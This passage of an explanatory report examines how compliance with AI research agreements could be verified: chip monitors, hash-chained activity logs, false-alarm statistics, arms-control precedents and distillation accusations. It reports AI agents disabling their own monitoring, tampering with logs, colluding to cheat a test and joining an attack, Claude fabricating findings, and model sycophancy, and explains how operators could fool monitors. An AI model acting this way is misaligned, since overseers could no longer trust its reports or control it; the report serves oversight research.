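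The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between answering prompts and secret training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Data centers contain thousands of chips. If 1,000 chips each had a monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive more than 100 false alarms an hour.

The true rate is also uncertain, because the chip was active for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The results for periods when it was answering are compatible with anything from zero to about six false alarms an hour.

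Innocent mistakes in making the reference recordings could cause many more false alarms. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading as suspicious. When the recordings came from a single day, it flagged an average of 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An operator could also cheat by secretly training a model while inspectors made the recordings, which left the monitor unable to recognize hidden training later.

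Kimpson cautioned that an alarm shows only that the chip did something its operator had not declared, which could be ordinary computing unrelated to AI. The operator might have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the plan. He compared an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation. If a company declares a training run and the dispute is about the run's purpose, this kind of monitor cannot settle it, and inspectors would have to consult the company's activity logs.

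### How a tamper-evident log works

An activity log records events such as commands, tool calls, code changes and training runs. A useful entry would give the time, the agent or person responsible, the action, and the code, data and chips involved. It might also include results and any notes the agent wrote while working.

Scher suggested that companies might have to keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code for later audit. Anyone who controls the computer where an ordinary log is stored can edit the log. A tamper-evident log usually combines signatures with hash-chaining.

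A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make different data with the same one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

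fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

If someone later alters entry 5, its fingerprint changes, which changes the fingerprint of every entry after it. Deleting entry 5 or inserting a new entry has the same effect.

The company also signs the log with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The company then cannot easily claim that somebody else wrote the entries, unless someone could have stolen the key.

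If the company keeps the only copy, it could still change entry 5, recalculate all the later fingerprints and sign the new version. Inspectors therefore need to receive the latest fingerprint regularly, perhaps every hour. They can later recalculate the chain and check whether it still produces the fingerprints they hold. The company could alter entries made since the last handover, but inspectors would detect changes to older ones. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the entries, so the company can keep its work secret until inspectors have a reason to read the log.

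A matching chain proves that the entries existed when the inspectors received the fingerprint and that nobody has changed them since. This could help an innocent company a good deal by letting it show, for example, that it had labeled a job as product testing months before anyone complained. But the chain can't show that the label was true.

The protection also depends on how long the company keeps the underlying data. Because training data and users' prompts can be highly sensitive, Baker and colleagues suggested that companies might store them for only a short period, perhaps days, if nobody finds a discrepancy. But if an accusation came a year later, inspectors would have fingerprints of deleted data, and the company, like Iraq, would lack the records to clear itself.

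### Whether the log is complete

Signing and hash-chaining protect the entries in a log but cannot reveal work that a company never logged. For example, a company could keep a complete and accurate log of nine machines and leave out a tenth.

Baker and colleagues propose looking for undeclared work by comparing the computing a company declares with the total expected from power use and other measurements. If a group of chips seems to have done 1,000 hours of work and the log accounts for 800, the company would have to explain the other 200. Those hours might have gone to banned research, or the logging software might have failed. Employees could also compare the company's declarations with what they know of their own work.

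None of this helps with a data center that inspectors do not know about, which Scher considered the most difficult challenge of all.

### What the work was for

Even a complete and honest log may not reveal the purpose of the work. In an invented example, an agreement lets companies test and repair AI products already on sale, including with short training runs. It bans research intended to make AI better at AI research. Inspectors read these entries about one reinforcement-learning job:

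| Time | Log entry | If the job is product testing | If the job is banned research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Agent 17 opens a job called "coding assistant quality" | Accurate label | Cover story |
| 09:04 | Loads the coding model now on sale | Product that needs testing | Strong model to build on |
| 09:07 | Selects 4,000 programming tasks, 600 of them about machine learning | Typical customer requests | Practice at AI research |
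| 09:15 | Changes the scoring to reward finished programs | Customers complained about unfinished ones | Research needs finished programs |
| 09:18 | Reserves 64 chips for six hours | Ordinary test | Small trial before a larger one |
| 09:25 | Starts reinforcement learning | Attempted repair | Attempted advance |
| 10:25 | Success on new tasks has risen from 58% to 61% | Repair is working | Method is working |
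| 10:31 | Halves the size of each learning step and restarts | Routine adjustment | Search for a better method |
| 12:31 | Success has reached 66% | Better repair | Better method |
| 12:40 | Tests the model on making a small AI train faster; success is up from 31% to 37% | Check on a task some customers need | Measurement of the banned ability |
| 12:52 | Saves the model in restricted storage | Protects a trade secret | Hides the result |
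| 12:55 | Notes "Gain confirmed, repeat with more chips" | Final check before release | Next stage of the project |

Every entry fits both explanations, and most would be about equally common under either, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. The test at 12:40 may be an exception. If 90% of banned jobs and 60% of product tests included a similar test, the ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a 5% suspicion to only about 7%. Similar entries from the same team on other days would add little, because the same customers and working habits could explain them all.

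The log is much better evidence on narrower questions, namely which model the agent used, how many chips it reserved and how far the scores rose. If the agreement had prohibited reinforcement learning on more than 32 chips, the entries at 09:18 and 09:25 would be strong evidence of a breach, whatever the job's purpose. To judge that purpose, inspectors would need other evidence, such as the customers' complaints or what the company later did with the saved model.

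It may also be unclear whose purpose counts. A manager may have asked only for a better coding assistant, and the agent may have chosen the 12:40 test by itself. The company might not be able to explain that choice either. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why some of its agents had acted as they did, even though it had its own records.

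## How AI research logs could be misread under political pressure

If a company cannot always explain what its own agents did, foreign inspectors reading its logs would sometimes be unable to explain it either, and their governments might still demand a verdict.

No agreement on AI research seems to be in force, so no government has yet accused another of breaking one. This section's account of how the errors over Yellow Rain and Iraq would recur in reading activity logs is therefore inference, and the inspectors in its examples are invented. There is a little evidence on the mistakes AI models might make in reading such records, and more on what happens when AI companies make public accusations based on their own records.

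### Old errors in new records

The CIA spun aluminum tubes to prove that they could serve as centrifuge rotors, which nobody disputed. Inspectors could make the same mistake with an AI model by treating what it can do as evidence of what it was built for. Suppose they copy a company's new coding assistant and find that it can halve the time a small AI takes to train. Other good coding assistants could probably do the same, because making an AI train faster is largely a matter of programming. The test therefore barely distinguishes a banned project from an ordinary product. An official who then calls the assistant an "automated AI researcher" is assuming a purpose that the test didn't show.

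Search tools could recreate the problem with the 1979 refugee interviews, when interpreters sent interviewers only people who reported attacks. An inspector with millions of log entries might search for words such as "restricted" or "bypass." An agent repairing a login page may write "bypass" as often as one hiding an experiment. The search may miss the entries that would explain the repair, such as a customer's complaint, because they contain none of the chosen words. The number of suspicious entries may depend mostly on how many jobs the company ran and which words the inspector picked, even if a file of 400 looks like a strong case.

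To judge how strong the 400 entries are as evidence, the inspector would have to run the same search on logs from laboratories that nobody suspects. Companies treat their logs as trade secrets and would have little reason to hand them over. The logs would also have to come from similar work, since a hospital's AI team might never write entries that are routine at an AI company. A small comparison would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If a screening program flags none of 1,000 innocent jobs, its false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, because a program with that rate would flag none of them about 5% of the time.

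An accuser could make the same mistake about missing log entries that analysts made about Iraq's missing weapons records, by assuming that only a guilty party would have them. Compliant companies also have gaps, because logging software crashes and disks fill up. Suppose that in a year 60% of violators and 30% of compliant companies have an unexplained gap of an hour or more. A gap then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises a 5% probability of a violation to about 10%.

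AI agents could cause a gap in the logs that nobody at the company wanted. Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents tried to tamper with logs while cheating on a test. Missing entries after such an episode would be evidence that the agents had misbehaved, but only weak evidence of a secret program.

When Iraq said its aluminum tubes were for rockets, American analysts dismissed the explanation as a cover story. AI research logs would contain many explanations to dismiss, because agents often write notes about why they are doing something. A suspicious inspector could treat "fix for customer complaint" as camouflage and "this could speed up our research" as a confession. Either reading may be right in a particular case, but an inspector who reads every note this way will find evidence of guilt whatever the agents wrote.

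Curveball's stories seemed stronger because they arrived in about a hundred reports. Repetition could do the same for a flag from a classifier, a program that sorts entries into suspicious and harmless. An inspector might mention the flag in a summary, which a ministry then cites in a briefing. If an ally who received the briefing reports the same concern, three documents are all based on that one flag.

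### A thousand false alarms

Suppose an agreement covers a million computing jobs a year, 10 of which are prohibited. A screen flags 80% of the prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will catch about 8 of the 10 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so less than 1% of the flagged jobs will be prohibited.

A screen that flagged 80% of prohibited jobs and 0.1% of permitted ones would be very good, with a likelihood ratio of 800. But if about 10 of a million jobs were prohibited, the odds that any one job was prohibited would start at about 1 to 100,000, and a flag would raise them to only about 1 to 125. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody would know. If 1,000 of the million jobs were prohibited, about 44% of the flags would be correct.

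A second check could help enormously or hardly at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes.

| Check | Prohibited jobs flagged | Permitted jobs flagged | Chance that a flagged job is prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| The same screen, run twice | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Two screens that share half their false alarms | 6.4 | 500 | 1.3% |
| Two independent screens | 6.4 | 1 | 86% |
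| One looser screen | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

In the rows with two screens, inspectors count only the jobs that both screens flag. The screens are unlikely to be fully independent if both are AI models trained on similar text, since both might wrongly flag the same unusual but innocent job.

Company-wide totals can be just as misleading. A compliant company that runs 100,000 jobs will have about 100 flags. If a company of that size ran all 10 prohibited jobs, it would have about 108. Because the number of false alarms varies by chance by about 10 from year to year, a count of 108 is only about 1.4 times as likely from the violator as from the compliant company. An accuser could still truthfully announce that inspectors had found more than a hundred suspicious jobs.

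The screen would still be useful, because it would reduce a million jobs to about 1,000 that people could examine. If each job took a specialist one working day, ten specialists would need about five months. Political pressure would matter most during those months, when officials had a list of suspicious jobs but few answers about them.

Officials might also ask for a looser screen after a scare. In the table, loosening the screen catches one more prohibited job and adds 9,000 false alarms. Officials cannot determine from statistics alone whether that exchange is worth making. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives an example from talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that each number reflected how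 much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from seismology.

Governments would also face time pressure. Daley points out that discovering a prohibited training run after developers have finished and copied the model informs governments too late to serve as a warning. This is a good reason to investigate alarms quickly, but it could also tempt a government to treat alarms as confirmed violations.

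### AI models as readers of logs

Inspectors would almost certainly use AI models to read that many entries. Companies already use them this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that hackers used the company's model Claude to break into organizations, and that Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data.

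According to the same report, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data while working for the hackers. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The hackers had to check its results before they could use them. Anthropic does not report how often Claude made similar mistakes for the company's own investigators, whose task was different. But an inspector who asked a model to find violations could get similar exaggerations, and they would be harder to check, because a claim about an experiment's purpose can't be tested the way a stolen password can, by trying it.

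The hackers also showed that a model may act on its user's account of what a task is for. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and Claude carried out work it should have refused. Each step looked legitimate by itself. An inspector who asks a model to "find the banned research in this log" also tells it what the logged work was for. The model may well then report more banned research than it would after a neutral question.

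Models also tend to agree with their users, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. If an inspector tells a model that she suspects a job and the model agrees, it may be doing little more than repeating her opinion. The size of these effects in log analysis is unknown. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a model the same research log with a neutral prompt and with an accusing one.

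### The hacking charge of November 2025

In its report on the hackers, Anthropic publicly accused a group sponsored by the Chinese state, saying it had "high confidence" that the group was responsible. The company said it had detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The targets were roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic said it had confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

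The report described the stages of the operation and estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It contained almost nothing that would let a reader check who the hackers were. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that Anthropic did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or name the organizations. Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report and criticized "accusations made without evidence."

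Security specialists complained more specifically about missing evidence. Investigators of a hacking campaign often publish indicators of compromise, technical traces that other organizations can look for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that Anthropic had published none, so others could not find out whether they were also victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticized the report for leaving little room for outside validation, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that the company had given no hint of why it blamed China.

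These objections affect some of Anthropic's claims more than others. Its records are direct evidence that somebody used Claude for hacking, and the organizations it notified could check that claim against their own systems. Identifying the people behind the accounts is harder, because they had reason to disguise themselves. Investigators would normally need evidence from outside the company's logs to show that a government sponsored the hackers, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people had used Claude.

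Nobody has shown that the attribution was wrong. Anthropic may have withheld its evidence to protect the victims or its detection methods, and it said it had worked with the authorities. But outsiders have only the company's word for the attribution, which was the part of the charge that mattered most to China.

### The copying charges of 2026

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. American developers forbid competitors from distilling their models, so whether distillation is permitted depends on who does it and why.

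In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to particular researchers |
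| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome," but it published a description of the evidence without the underlying records.

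Anthropic conceded that a typical prompt from these accounts might seem harmless by itself, and relied instead on the pattern of hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. This reasoning is sound because entries that fit two explanations separately can strongly favor one of them in combination. The strength of that evidence depends on how often ordinary customers produce the same pattern. A business that uses Claude to sort a million documents will also repeat one prompt many times, though probably not from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic said the traffic was distinct from normal use. Unlike the Yellow Rain investigators, it had plenty of ordinary cases to compare with, but it did not publish the comparison.

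Some of Anthropic's evidence was weaker. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, but many legitimate customers also switch quickly to a better model. The request data that matched Moonshot's senior staff would be much harder to explain innocently, if the match was as close as Anthropic implied.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by a model builder, accepted that Anthropic had reason for concern but doubted that the copying mattered as much as the company suggested. It judged that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on a DeepSeek model. The exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax might amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, which could meaningfully improve a model. But training on another model's answers sometimes makes the new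 model worse, so nobody can calculate the benefit just by counting exchanges. Anthropic's logs could show which answers the accounts received, but not what the developers did with them.

The White House soon made its own version of the charge, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he also defended "legitimate AI distillation" as vital to open innovation.

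Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 had come out on July 15, which would have given his company only 15 days to train a leading model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that other experts called the accusation "reckless" and noted the lack of evidence. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the AI company Snorkel, also thought two weeks was far too short.

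If Moonshot had no earlier access to Fable, the dates are good evidence that it did not build K3 mainly by copying that model. They are much weaker evidence that it copied nothing, because Anthropic's charge in February concerned older versions of Claude, and a developer could add some of another model's answers late in training. Moonshot could therefore be guilty of a lesser charge even if the most dramatic one is false, much as Iraq was breaking import rules with tubes that were not for centrifuges.

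On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese developers and listing the American models that each had allegedly copied. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot's list had 18 models, including Fable, and that the agencies acknowledged that distillation is also common in legitimate work. The agencies wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness." The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that being aware of the copying is different from directing it. CyberScoop went further than the agencies in its own summary, saying that Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice.

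The agencies also suggested that American companies should secretly give altered answers to users they suspect of copying. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way to know. Unlike a publicly accused laboratory, these customers could not dispute the accusation.

China's Commerce Ministry had said that the July accusation lacked "any actual evidence" and applied a double standard, since American companies had distilled Chinese models too. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from a Georgetown University research center, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures,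 according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Four of the companies named in the advisory did not immediately respond to questions for AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The ministry's awkward defense and the companies' silence are not strong evidence of guilt, because an innocent company might also leave the reply to its government.

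*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on September 30. By then two AI companies, the White House and three agencies had made similar charges. How strongly this agreement supports the charge depends on where each accuser got its information. OpenAI has its own logs, so its charge adds evidence if it identified the accounts independently. But Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and the authorities, and that other companies' observations supported some of its conclusions. A mistaken identification could spread through the same exchanges. The three agencies may have had their own secret intelligence, but to the extent that they relied on the companies' records, their advisory repeated the companies' evidence.

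The accusers also had interests at stake. Anthropic argued that the copying strengthened the case for restricting exports of AI chips to China, a policy it already supported, and the advisory appeared shortly before planned talks between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. On balance, the details still suggest that at least some large-scale copying took place, but the accusers' interests are a reason to have someone neutral examine the records.

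### Where logs are better than leaves

Inspectors can copy a log without using it up. The Army had to divide the Phu Bia powder to share it with Porton Down, and the blood samples from the Yellow Rain investigation no longer exist. Ten laboratories could each receive the same log and use its cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that their copies matched. Dirty glassware could not contaminate the log, and it would last as long as someone kept the files. Mirocha and his critics could only argue about what had happened to a powder, but two teams that disagreed about a log could compare their reasoning about the same entry.

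Outsiders have already re-examined the records of AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They established from transcripts and messages that the agents had worked out a way to cheat within four hours.

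The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had far better access than outsiders had to the evidence about Al-Shifa or Iraq's tubes, but that access depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI had decided which week counted as part of the incident. A government or company accused of breaking an agreement would have more reason than OpenAI did to narrow the search. Harack and colleagues note that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation.

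Inspectors can sometimes also rerun a job. In the invented log of the coding assistant, 600 of the 4,000 training tasks were about machine learning. If the company had kept the code, data and starting model, inspectors could repeat the training without those 600 tasks. If the assistant still improved just as much on the work that customers had complained about, the machine-learning tasks would have been unnecessary for the stated purpose, which would count somewhat against the company. If the improvement disappeared, the company's explanation would be more plausible. Neither result would be conclusive. For example, a developer might include unnecessary tasks out of habit or because nobody had checked whether they were needed.

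A large training run can be repeated, unlike the tests at the center of the worst disputes over Yellow Rain, though repeating it could be expensive and the result might differ slightly even with the same settings. A model can also reread the logs with no memory of its earlier answer, which a human analyst who has spent a year on an accusation cannot do.

Because logs are easy to copy, companies and governments are also reluctant to share them. Daley warns that even limited reports on computing could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, and that better AI will extract more from old data. A government that fears this will release less, which will raise its rivals' doubts and lead critics within those rival countries to demand more access. An innocent laboratory could then look as secretive as a guilty one, even though the records that might clear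 it were intact on its own computers.

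## Procedures that guard against false accusation

Intact records can clear an innocent laboratory only if both sides trust whoever reads them, and the reader follows rules that both sides accepted before the dispute. Arms control inspectors have worked under such rules for decades, and several would have caught mistakes that American officials made over Yellow Rain.

### What the critics recommended

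Meselson and Robinson ended their study of the affair by advising future investigators to avoid leading questions in interviews, check each witness's story a second time, look for other people who were in the same place, and seek wide criticism of their theories.

They advised chemists looking for traces of a poison to also test blanks, artificial samples known to contain none of it, preferably before and after each unknown sample. A positive blank would reveal contamination. They also recommended that an independent laboratory confirm any important result, and that any laboratory that had handled more than traces of the poison be barred from doing the tests, which would have ruled out Mirocha's.

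Tucker was more concerned with who investigates. The officials who directed the American inquiry had a strong political stake in the result, so he wanted an independent body with a trained team on call and methods agreed in advance. He also stressed custody, a reliable record of everyone who has held a sample. Refugees had collected the yellow spots, and anyone could have swapped or contaminated them on the way to a laboratory.

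He found a less obvious fault in the controls. Officials cited clean blood samples from people outside the attack zones but never established that these people ate the same food as the alleged victims, so the comparison could not rule out moldy food.

Tucker also argued that a government needs less evidence to ask for access than to punish. He thought a charge that was more likely true than false might be enough to justify expressing concern or requesting an inspection, but that sanctions required something close to the proof needed in a criminal court.

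### Split samples and a right to comment

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The inspected state's staff normally take the samples while inspectors watch, and the state may keep a portion. According to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, inspectors divide a sample into eight parts, give one to the state, use two on site and set aside five for outside laboratories.

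At least two laboratories must analyze any sample that leaves the site. Laboratories qualify by passing regular tests, which cover custody as well as chemistry, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. An accused state can check the result by testing its own portion of the sample, which Sudan could not do with the soil from Al-Shifa.

The convention also gives the accused state a chance to answer. Inspectors must hand over their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing and complete a report within 10 days. The state's written comments go into an annex, and inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may have their own observations attached. If uncertainties remain, the OPCW's director-general asks the state to explain before taking the matter to the governing council.

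Many problems never lead to accusations. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reported that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had dealt with shortfalls through informal clarification, technical help and council decisions that set targets.

For more serious suspicions, a member can demand a challenge inspection of another member at short notice. The council can stop the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote if it finds the request frivolous or abusive. As Baker and colleagues note, no challenge inspection has ever taken place, so nobody knows how well this protection works.

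The IAEA has a similar rule for nuclear material in its Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors wider access and that many states have accepted. If the agency finds an inconsistency in a state's declarations, it must give the state a chance to explain before drawing a conclusion. It normally asks for an explanation before requesting access, but it can request access first if waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit.

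### Telling the SS-20 from the SS-25

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister could hide an SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the two sides found a way to tell the missiles apart by their neutron patterns, which differed because the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one.

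The United States and Soviet Union's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* set out the test:

1. Soviet officials presented nine canisters of each type, and American inspectors chose two of each.
2. Soviet staff measured the neutrons at 73 or more points around each canister while the inspectors watched. They took two readings at every point, and a third if the first two differed by more than 30%.
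3. Both sides recorded the results together and signed them. The inspectors then had one canister of each type opened to confirm what was inside.
4. At later inspections, the inspectors compared readings at up to 14 points with those from the known SS-25s. If every reading was within 50% of the earlier one, the missile counted as permitted.
5. If any reading differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister.
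6. Even if every reading matched, the inspectors could choose one canister at the site for opening.

The inspected side could also examine the instrument. The Americans had to bring three detectors, and the Soviet side chose one to buy and keep.

An odd reading led inspectors to look inside the canister, so neither government had to accuse the other. The threshold was already in writing, so neither side could choose a more convenient one after seeing the results. The CIA had no such restraint when it compared Iraq's tubes with one centrifuge design and then another.

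Counting warheads could settle only the kind of dispute the test's designers had foreseen. It was no help when the United States accused Russia of deploying a new missile, the 9M729, whose range the treaty banned. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that the treaty's commission arrange for Russia to show the missile to American experts, who could estimate its range partly from the size of its fuel tanks. The two governments never resolved the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

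*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that inspectors have no such physical measurement for AI. They could still compare a suspect log with known examples, using a threshold agreed in advance.

### The dispute over Douma

Good procedures do not guarantee that people will accept the result. On April 7, 2018, an attack killed 43 civilians in Douma, a rebel-held Syrian town near Damascus. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission concluded that the weapon was chlorine. The position of two gas cylinders at the scene and the damage around them suggested that they had fallen from the air.

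Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped collect information in Douma, thought it more likely that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand. His unpublished assessment leaked in 2019. The mission had instead relied on three outside experts. *The Douma chemical weapons investigation and the role of Ian Henderson* (2020) reports that these experts came from different countries, worked independently and used different methods. It was published by al-bab, a website highly critical of those who say the attack was staged.

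Henderson said he belonged to the mission, while the OPCW said he had only assisted it temporarily, according to al-bab. A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, also challenged how the OPCW had handled the evidence. In an open letter quoted by al-bab (2019), supporters of the dissenters said that the suppression of internal debate "appears to have been systematic." The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, replied that individuals in any thorough inquiry "express subjective views" and stood by the conclusion, according to Dawn's *Chemical warfare watchdog hits back at Syria report doubters*.

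A separate OPCW team then spent two years on the case. OPCW (2023) stresses that this team did its own investigation and also built on the first mission's findings. The team found "reasonable grounds" to hold the Syrian government responsible, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

The OPCW has the stronger case, since three experts and a second team outweigh one engineer's assessment. But all of them worked for the same organization and studied the same scene, so their agreement is not fully independent. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, a paper by critics of the investigation, therefore sensibly proposed that a panel independent of the OPCW repeat the engineering studies using the cylinders found at the scene. These were the main physical evidence, and inspectors had sealed them and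 left them with the Syrian government, which was the accused party. Syria later reported that an air strike in June 2021 had destroyed the cylinders, so nobody can now re-examine them.

The OPCW could also have published Henderson's assessment alongside the three experts' replies. The convention allows but does not require inspectors to attach differing observations to an ordinary inspection report, and the OPCW did not regard Henderson as a member of the mission. Publishing both would probably not have satisfied Syria or Russia, but it would have let other readers compare the engineering arguments and made the leak look less like the exposure of a secret.

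Whelan (2026) announced that an international labor tribunal had ordered the OPCW to pay damages and reverse its sanction against him for alleged breaches of confidentiality. Al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026) points out that the case depended on the OPCW's disciplinary procedures. Some writers said the ruling vindicated the claim that the attack was staged, but an organization can treat a dissenter unfairly and still be correct about chlorine.

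### The same steps for logs

Each safeguard has a rough equivalent for activity logs. Nobody seems to have tried the whole set on AI research, so the table is a proposal.

| Safeguard | Step for logs | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Methods agreed in advance | Fix the screens, thresholds and questions before anyone is under suspicion | The CIA matched tubes to several centrifuge designs |
| Custody | Give both sides identical copies and check their fingerprints | Refugees' samples had no reliable record of custody |
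| Blanks and controls | Mix suspect logs with ordinary and staged ones, without labels | Haig spoke before most of the controls arrived |
| Second laboratory | Use two teams that have no contact until both have reported | One laboratory produced most of the positive results |
| Open criticism | Write down innocent explanations and what each predicts | Haig's symptom table had no column for disease |
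| Right of reply | Let the company answer from its wider records before any finding | Analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story |
| Correction | Publish a failed charge as prominently as the original | The United States never withdrew the Yellow Rain charge |

In the blind review, readers would not know which log had raised suspicion, and the ordinary logs would all come from similar work. Specialists would also create staged logs by carrying out banned work under the inspectors' supervision. These logs would test whether the readers can recognize a violation.

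The two teams should use different AI models, and neither should learn why the inspection began, to keep them from making the same mistakes. Each written explanation resembles a column in Heuer's table of competing hypotheses, but it must also name a record that inspectors could look for.

The duty to correct a false accusation is the hardest to enforce, because the accuser has the least reason to fulfill it. A neutral secretariat could publish the correction instead. Corrections would help accusers keep their credibility in the long run. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, wrote that the Yellow Rain affair had led many American allies to conclude that the United States could not be trusted to keep its evidence straight.

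### The coding assistant's log under review

Suppose a screen has flagged the invented job in which an agent retrained a coding assistant and then tested it on speeding up the training of a small AI. Inspectors start with a 5% probability that this was banned research. Before reading the log, they write down what they expect to find elsewhere. The figures that follow are invented.

| Explanation | What other records should contain |
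|---|---|
| The company was repairing its product | Earlier customer complaints, and a later release of the improved assistant |
| The 12:40 test was routine | The same test in most other product jobs |
| The agent chose the test itself | No instruction from a person to run it |
| The job was banned research | A larger job that builds on the saved model and concentrates on machine learning |

Each team then receives 25 unlabeled logs. One is the suspect log, 20 come from ordinary product testing and four are staged violations. The first team flags the suspect log and all four staged violations, but it also flags six of the 20 ordinary logs, a false-alarm rate of 30%. At that rate, even if the team caught every violation, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3, enough to raise a 5% probability of a violation to about 15%.

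The second team also flags the suspect log, along with five of the six ordinary logs that the first team flagged. Because the two teams raise nearly the same false alarms, their agreement adds little evidence of a violation. With only twenty controls, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which would put the probability of a violation between about 9% and 31%.

The company replies by showing inspectors customer complaints about unfinished programs, in a supervised room on its own premises. The log's fingerprints confirm that the complaints existed before the job began. The company also shows that the 12:40 test ran in 190 of its last 200 product jobs, so the test no longer looks suspicious. The agent's closing note about repeating the work with more chips still needs an explanation, and the inspectors ask to see the next job.

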